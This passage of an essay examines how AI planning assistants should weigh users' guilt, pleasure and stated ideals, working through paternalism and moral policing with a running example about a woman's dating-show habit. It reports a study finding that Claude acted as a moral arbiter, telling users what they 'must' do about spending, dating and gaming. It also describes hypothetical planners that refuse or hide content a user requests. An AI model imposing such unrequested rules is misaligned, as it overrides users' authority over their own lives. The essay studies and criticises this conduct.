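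People can also remember what they learned from guilt after the feeling has gone. If Dana works out that she feels guilty because she has stopped reading, she can write that down, set aside two evenings a week for novels and let the guilt go. Easing the guilt before she knows its cause is riskier, because she may lose the only sign that something is wrong.

### Choosing which side to change

A system should find out whether the activity harms anyone before it tries to ease the guilt or cut back the pleasure. If it does cause harm, easing the guilt first is a mistake, even if the user asks. In *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, some users were disturbed by the kind of pornography they had watched, which they often described as demeaning or unethical. One man said it "crosses many thick ethical red lines". If he is worried about how the performers were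 treated, telling him that most men watch pornography doesn't address his worry. Harm to the user counts too, so a system should not help the woman with the eating disorder skip lunch, however sincerely she asks.

When nobody is at risk, an assistant should next find out whether the guilt remains once the person is informed and calm. A teenager who believes that masturbation will make him infertile may stop feeling guilty once he learns that it won't. If a man thinks he must be an addict because he watches pornography at all, the assistant can explain what the diagnosis requires. It should then ask him about his guilt again on another day, when he feels neither craving nor remorse. If he still thinks pornography is wrong, his objection is a moral belief rather than a misunderstanding.

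It also matters whether the standard is Dana's own. If her discomfort disappears when she imagines watching unobserved, the planner has more reason to protect her privacy than to hide the show. Discomfort that remains may still reflect other people's standards, since people can internalise shame.

Finally, the system should ask which change the user wants. "I wish I could just enjoy this" and "I wish I could stop" are different requests, but a user making either could give the same ratings of 7 and 4. If the activity is harmless and the user has the relevant facts, the system should follow her request. The planner's objective can't replace that request, because a planner designed to raise net affect will tend to favour easing guilt, and one designed to serve ideals will tend to favour curbing pleasure.

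Suppose Dana's show hurts nobody, she has disapproved of her viewing for weeks, she would disapprove even in private, and she asks for help to watch less. The planner should then help her cut back, and it can be kind about lapses. If she turns out to feel guilty only because of her mother's remarks, and she asks for help to get rid of the guilt, the planner should stop reminding her about novels. If she asks for neither kind of help, it should leave her taste and her guilt alone and offer her the evening's options.

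### Changing when or how

Dana may be able to keep both the show and her standard. Suppose she has two free evenings a week, and her guilt about the show would fall from 4 to 1 if she watched it on a Friday, when she has no work the next day.

| Plan | Tuesday | Friday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show on both evenings | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 9 |
| Novel on both evenings | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Novel on Tuesday, show on Friday | 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 10 |

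The mixed plan gives her the most net affect without trying to change her values. It also fits her verdict if her objection is to watching on work nights. This is the strategic indulgence described earlier, and it works only if her guilt falls. If Friday's guilt were above 3, two evenings with the novel would score higher.

If watching on a different day doesn't help, she may be able to change how she watches. If she feels guilty about watching alone, she could save the show for evenings with her sister. The man who worries about how performers are treated could look for producers whose practices he can check. None of this helps someone whose faith forbids pornography in any form or amount. Watching it on Friday instead would still be a lapse, so he has to choose between changing his conduct, changing his belief and living with the conflict.

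## When serving someone's ideals becomes paternalism or moral policing

Suppose the man whose faith forbids pornography decides to give it up and asks an assistant to block the sites. The assistant is then helping him keep a rule he chose. If it blocked them unasked because its developer thought he would be happier without them, that would be paternalism. If it blocked them unasked because the developer thought watching pornography was sinful, that would be moral policing. The sites are blocked in all three cases, but the cases differ in who chose the rule and why the assistant applies it.

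### Dworkin's conditions for paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, who defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires, also produced the best-known analysis of paternalism. On his account, one party treats a person paternalistically if all of these are true:

- It interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
- It does so without her consent.
- It does so only because it believes that this will be good for her, or will promote her interests or values.

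Dana can easily ignore a suggestion to read the novel, so it doesn't interfere with her. Falsely telling her that the show is unavailable tonight does interfere. Moving the show to the bottom of a long menu in the hope that she won't find it is arguably interference too, since she can't object to steering she doesn't know about.

The last condition includes a person's values, so a planner can be paternalistic even when it serves an ideal that person sincerely holds. Dana's wish to watch less doesn't give the planner permission to make her watch less, just as a diner's wish to eat less cheese doesn't give the waiter permission to take it away.

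Dana gave permission at noon, though, and at nine she seems to withdraw it. In a 1972 essay, Dworkin discussed Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said once he heard the Sirens. The crew had his consent when they ignored him. But Odysseus had excellent reason to think his later orders would be mad and would get him killed. Dana risks only an evening of television, and she may have a good reason for changing her mind.

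### Correcting her means or replacing her ends

Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means would defeat their own ends. A strong paternalist is also willing to override the ends. If Dana wants to be asleep by eleven and doesn't realise that tonight's episode is double length, stopping her would be weak paternalism, and telling her how long it lasts wouldn't be paternalism. If she knows how long it is and would rather watch than sleep, a planner that stops her is overriding her end, which is strong paternalism.

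A planner can make almost any interference look like a correction of means by describing the person's end vaguely enough. For example, it could justify hiding the show as merely helping Dana get what she wants, because she wants a good life and reading makes for one. One safeguard is to check whether Dana would recognise the end from something she has said.

That raises the separate question of whether she stated the ideal or the planner attributed it to her. The examples below combine the two distinctions.

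| | Dana stated the ideal | The planner imputed the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| It addresses her means | "You wanted to be asleep by eleven, and this ends at half past" | "You seem tired, and this ends at half past eleven" |
| It replaces her end | It treats "I'd like to read more" as a ban on television | It decides that someone with her education must want to be a reader |

The remark about tiredness is harmless, because Dana can say that she isn't tired. The table's lower row is more worrying. Stretching a stated ideal may be the more tempting mistake, because the planner can point to Dana's own words. Imputed ideals are also unreliable, because people tend to see whatever they themselves admire as someone's true self.

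### How moral policing differs

Moral policing enforces a standard, whether or not this does the person any good. When a state does so by law, philosophers call it legal moralism. A paternalist who learned that dating shows left Dana rested and cheerful, and that she approved of watching them, would have no reason to interfere, but someone policing her morals still would, because they consider such shows vulgar or indecent.

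Paternalism and moral policing can be hard to tell apart if the developer believes that being virtuous is part of living well. The developer can then hide an indecent show for Dana's own good and sincerely deny that it is enforcing a moral code. But unless Dana shares that view of what is good for her, the developer is judging her wellbeing by its own standard.

Moral policing here refers only to policing harmless conduct. An assistant that won't help a man read his partner's private messages is not moral policing, because it is protecting the partner. Using a block to help the religious man keep his own rule is not moral policing either, but applying the same block to his flatmate would be.

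A system can also police people without blocking anything. If the planner plays the show every night but remarks each time that such programmes demean the contestants, it is moralising to Dana even though it does what she asked. Reminding her of her own rule is not moralising, at least the first few times. If she asks it to stop and it carries on, the reminders no longer serve her.

### AI as a moral arbiter

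Some AI systems already pass judgement on people's habits, usually because users ask them to. *Who's in Charge?* looked for this and related problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: the AI distorting the user's beliefs about reality, the user leaving value judgements to the AI, and the user leaving it decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

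Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

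The researchers also had a model summarise groups of similar conversations, so nobody had to read them. In one group, which the model rated moderate, Claude acted as a moral arbiter over spending, dating, gaming, substance use and social media. It told users what they "should" and "must" do and prescribed rigid routines, without directing them back to their own values. Users asked whether their choices were okay, accepted Claude's descriptions of their habits as virtuous or pathological, and often adopted its standards.

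This isn't paternalism by Dworkin's conditions, because the users wanted a verdict and could ignore it. The paper accepts that deferring to someone isn't always a problem. But these conversations weaken the distinction between stated and imputed ideals. Suppose a man asks whether he plays too many video games, and the AI tells him that he is wasting his life. The next day he says, "I must stop gaming." A planner that searched his messages for his ideals would treat that sentence as his own ideal, though an AI had supplied it.

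In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users tended to rate those with a moderate or severe risk favourably, and this held for all three kinds of risk. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked what mattered to them.

Training on such ratings may not correct the habit. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then picked the best replies using a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. The share of replies that took over the user's judgement did not change much.

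It is harder to say what the AI should do instead. The paper's ideal is an AI that offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values. A man who asks whether he games too much might reasonably find that evasive. Without judging his character, the AI could tell him that he has played 30 hours this week and slept five hours a night, give an honest opinion if he wants one, and ask what he would rather be doing.

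### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a new constitution that it uses in training Claude, a month after those conversations took place, in January 2026. The conversations therefore can't show whether it has made a difference. Under the constitution, Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude should also care about their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic", and the document calls moralising disrespectful.

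The constitution accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Claude has to predict what the person would endorse, and it could mistakenly attribute to them an ideal they don't hold. Another of the constitution's examples limits what may follow from such a mistake. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. In Dana's case, Claude would remind her of her rule and play the show.

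OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and aims to maximise their autonomy where this is safe and feasible. To "avoid being paternalistic", it gives as many instructions as possible the lowest level of authority, where context alone can override them. If a user gives two conflicting instructions, the later one replaces the earlier, so on a strict reading the assistant would give Dana the show.

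The October 2026 revision is more ambitious. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A system can respect autonomy in the 2025 sense largely by doing as users ask, but strengthening someone's ability to choose may involve questioning what she asks for, which gives a model more room both to help and to meddle.

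In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism when it privately decides what someone "really" wants, because it replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

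According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may assume that the user still wants the predictable hours she once mentioned, if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. This rule is also sensible for ideals that a model attributes to a user. If the planner moved novels up Dana's menu because it believed she wanted to read more, it would have to tell her.

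One of the new examples is almost Dana's case. A user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model asks once and places the order if the user confirms. It shouldn't ask at all about cupcakes for a child's class, because the rule was about impulses. thezvi notes that if the user says from the start that they want the cake despite the rule, the model orders it without asking.

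Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves to a rule that is at least considerably harder to undo than this. Thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. A harder example would be a user who has confirmed an exception 20 nights in a row. By then the rule is poor evidence of what she wants, and the model should probably ask whether to keep it.

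Both documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### OpenAI's plan for erotica

OpenAI has also had to decide whether to offer a pleasure that many people condemn. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

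The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. It delayed the launch twice and in March shelved the plan indefinitely after opposition from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

Reports give several reasons why OpenAI stopped working on an adult mode for ChatGPT. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times on fears that a sexual chatbot would encourage unhealthy attachments to AI and expose minors to sexual content. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot reports that the company also said it was refocusing on other products.

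None of the stated reasons is that erotica is wrong, so judging by them, the decision wasn't moral policing. The worry about attachment is paternalistic in spirit, since it concerns the good of adults who would have chosen the feature. The worry about minors isn't paternalism towards adults, and the wish to concentrate on other products is a business reason. Because the motives were mixed, the decision fails Dworkin's "only because" condition for paternalism. A company also probably doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty by declining to make a product, particularly when competitors offer something similar. The case would be different if ChatGPT had lectured adults for asking for erotica.

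### Consented guidance and technocratic imposition

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. The group, drawn from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recognises that such a system could become paternalistic if it hid its assumptions about the good life, pushed users towards a narrow set of values and defended this as kindness.

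They therefore distinguish consented guidance from technocratic imposition. In consented guidance, users permit a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals from moment to moment. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines those goals or enforces them on the users' behalf. Users who just want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one.

The distinction rightly leaves the decision to the person, but it doesn't settle how much she has authorised. Dana might agree to "support for your long-term wellbeing" when she installs the planner, without imagining that it would withhold a show. If a developer then decides what "wellbeing" covers, she has consented to guidance towards goals that someone else defined. Her noon instruction is much better authorisation because it names the show and the evening. Even so, consented guidance as the paper describes it favours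 her higher-order goals over her immediate ones, and Sugden would ask why the goal she states at noon should have that priority at nine. An answer consistent with the paper is that she gave the goal that priority and can withdraw it.

### Five answers at nine o'clock

At noon, Dana told the planner not to play the dating show tonight. At nine she asks for it, without mentioning her earlier instruction. The planner could play it without comment, play it and remind her of the instruction, ask whether she wants to make an exception, make her wait 40 minutes, or refuse. The table shows when each view of wellbeing would favour or allow each response.

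| Response | Feelings | Wants | Reflective verdict | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | If other responses would feel worse | If she cares a lot about deciding for herself | If she has changed her mind | Yes |
| Comply and remind | If she often switches off and feels better for it | If she often switches off | Yes, but the reminder comes late | Yes, unless she has told it to stop |
| Ask | If asking often changes her choice | Yes | Yes | Yes, once |
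| Delay | If the craving fades and waiting isn't unpleasant | If the craving fades | If her verdict stands | If she set the delay |
| Refuse | If it would barely annoy her | If she cares little about deciding for herself | If her verdict stands, and then only in part | Hardly ever |

On the feelings view, the best response depends on how Dana reacts. Watching the show scores 3 for net affect and reading the novel scores 4. Suppose asking about her rule raises her guilt from 4 to 5 if she still watches, which lowers the show's score to 2. Asking then improves her evening on average only if she switches to the novel more than half the time. Refusing gives her the novel's 4 minus her annoyance, so refusing is worse than complying if the annoyance exceeds 1.

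On the desire theory, counting Dana's volition, the show scores −2 and the novel 2, but she probably also wants to decide for herself. If that want has a strength of *m*, complying scores −2 + *m* and refusing scores 2 − *m*, so refusing is better only if *m* is below 2. Most adults would care more than that about a planner overruling them at home, so complying would usually score higher.

Refusal also achieves less than someone who defends the reflective verdict might expect. Dana didn't want her desire for the show to move her, but by nine it has already moved her to ask. If she reads after the planner refuses, it is because the planner left her nothing else to do. She avoids an evening she disapproves of, but she hasn't acted on the desire to read, which is the one she wanted to act on. If the planner asks her a question instead and she answers, "No, you're right, I'll read", she has acted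 on that desire.

On the free-choice view, asking is acceptable because it leaves the decision to her. A delay that she set herself can also be acceptable, but a refusal that lasts all evening is hard to justify.

Asking once therefore has the widest support, and the planner can use Dana's answer to decide what to do. If she says she has had a dreadful day and no longer cares about the rule, the planner should play the show. If she says she still wishes she wouldn't watch but wants to anyway, it should play the show unless she set a delay, and perhaps offer to set a delay for tomorrow. The feelings view gives the planner a reason to stop asking if the question only ever makes her feel worse.

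### If she never made a rule

Now suppose Dana said nothing at noon, and the planner has only inferred from her habits that she disapproves of her viewing. If the inference is right, her guilt, her volition and her reflective verdict are the same as before, and so are the scores on the first three views. On those views, the rule mattered only as evidence of what was good for her, so a planner with enough other evidence would not need it.

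But the rule also gave the planner permission to interfere. Without it, a delay or a refusal would meet all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism, because the planner would be interfering with Dana without her consent and for her own good. This would be true even if the planner understood her perfectly. A developer can use a theory of wellbeing to work out which evening is better for Dana, but that doesn't determine who is entitled to impose it on her.

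Here the planner has no rule to remind her of, and asking "Are you sure you want to watch this?" suggests that she shouldn't. The planner should play the show. If it has good reason to think she is unhappy with her evenings, it can ask her on a Saturday morning whether she would like any rules for them, explain why it is asking, and drop the subject if she says no.

### When silence is profitable

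One objection is that playing the show without comment isn't neutral if the company benefits from Dana's weakness. It may have chosen the trailer she saw at dinner, set the next episode to start automatically and trained its recommender on viewing time. If so, by nine o'clock it has spent the evening making her request more likely, and it has a self-interested reason to describe its silence as respect for her autonomy.

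Suppose Dana watches for two hours on each of five weeknights, and a single question would reduce this to three nights. A company paid by the hour would lose 40% of its weekday income from her, which gives it a strong motive to describe such questions as paternalistic. Exploiting her craving can undermine her control over her evening as much as paternalism would, though it isn't paternalism, because the company isn't acting for her good. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that responses should serve users' benefit and not the company's revenue. This is the right principle, but outsiders can't easily check whether a product follows it.

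The objection is a clearer reason to remove the pressure than to oppose Dana. Without deciding what kind of person she ought to be, the company can turn off automatic play, stop sending trailers at dinner and train its recommender on something other than hours watched. If it keeps those features, it is less justified in treating her request at nine as a free choice that it merely carries out, and it has more reason to offer her a rule at noon.

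Outsiders can also check whether a product makes it easier to set and keep rules that raise the company's income than rules that lower it. If Dana's rule "never let me miss an episode" takes effect immediately and never expires, while "don't let me watch on weeknights" needs four confirmations and expires on Sunday, the company is steering her. The same comparison can expose a company that profits from guilt. A firm that sells a coaching subscription earns more if Dana feels bad about her evenings, so its planner might remind her of her ideals every night and never mention that she could drop them.
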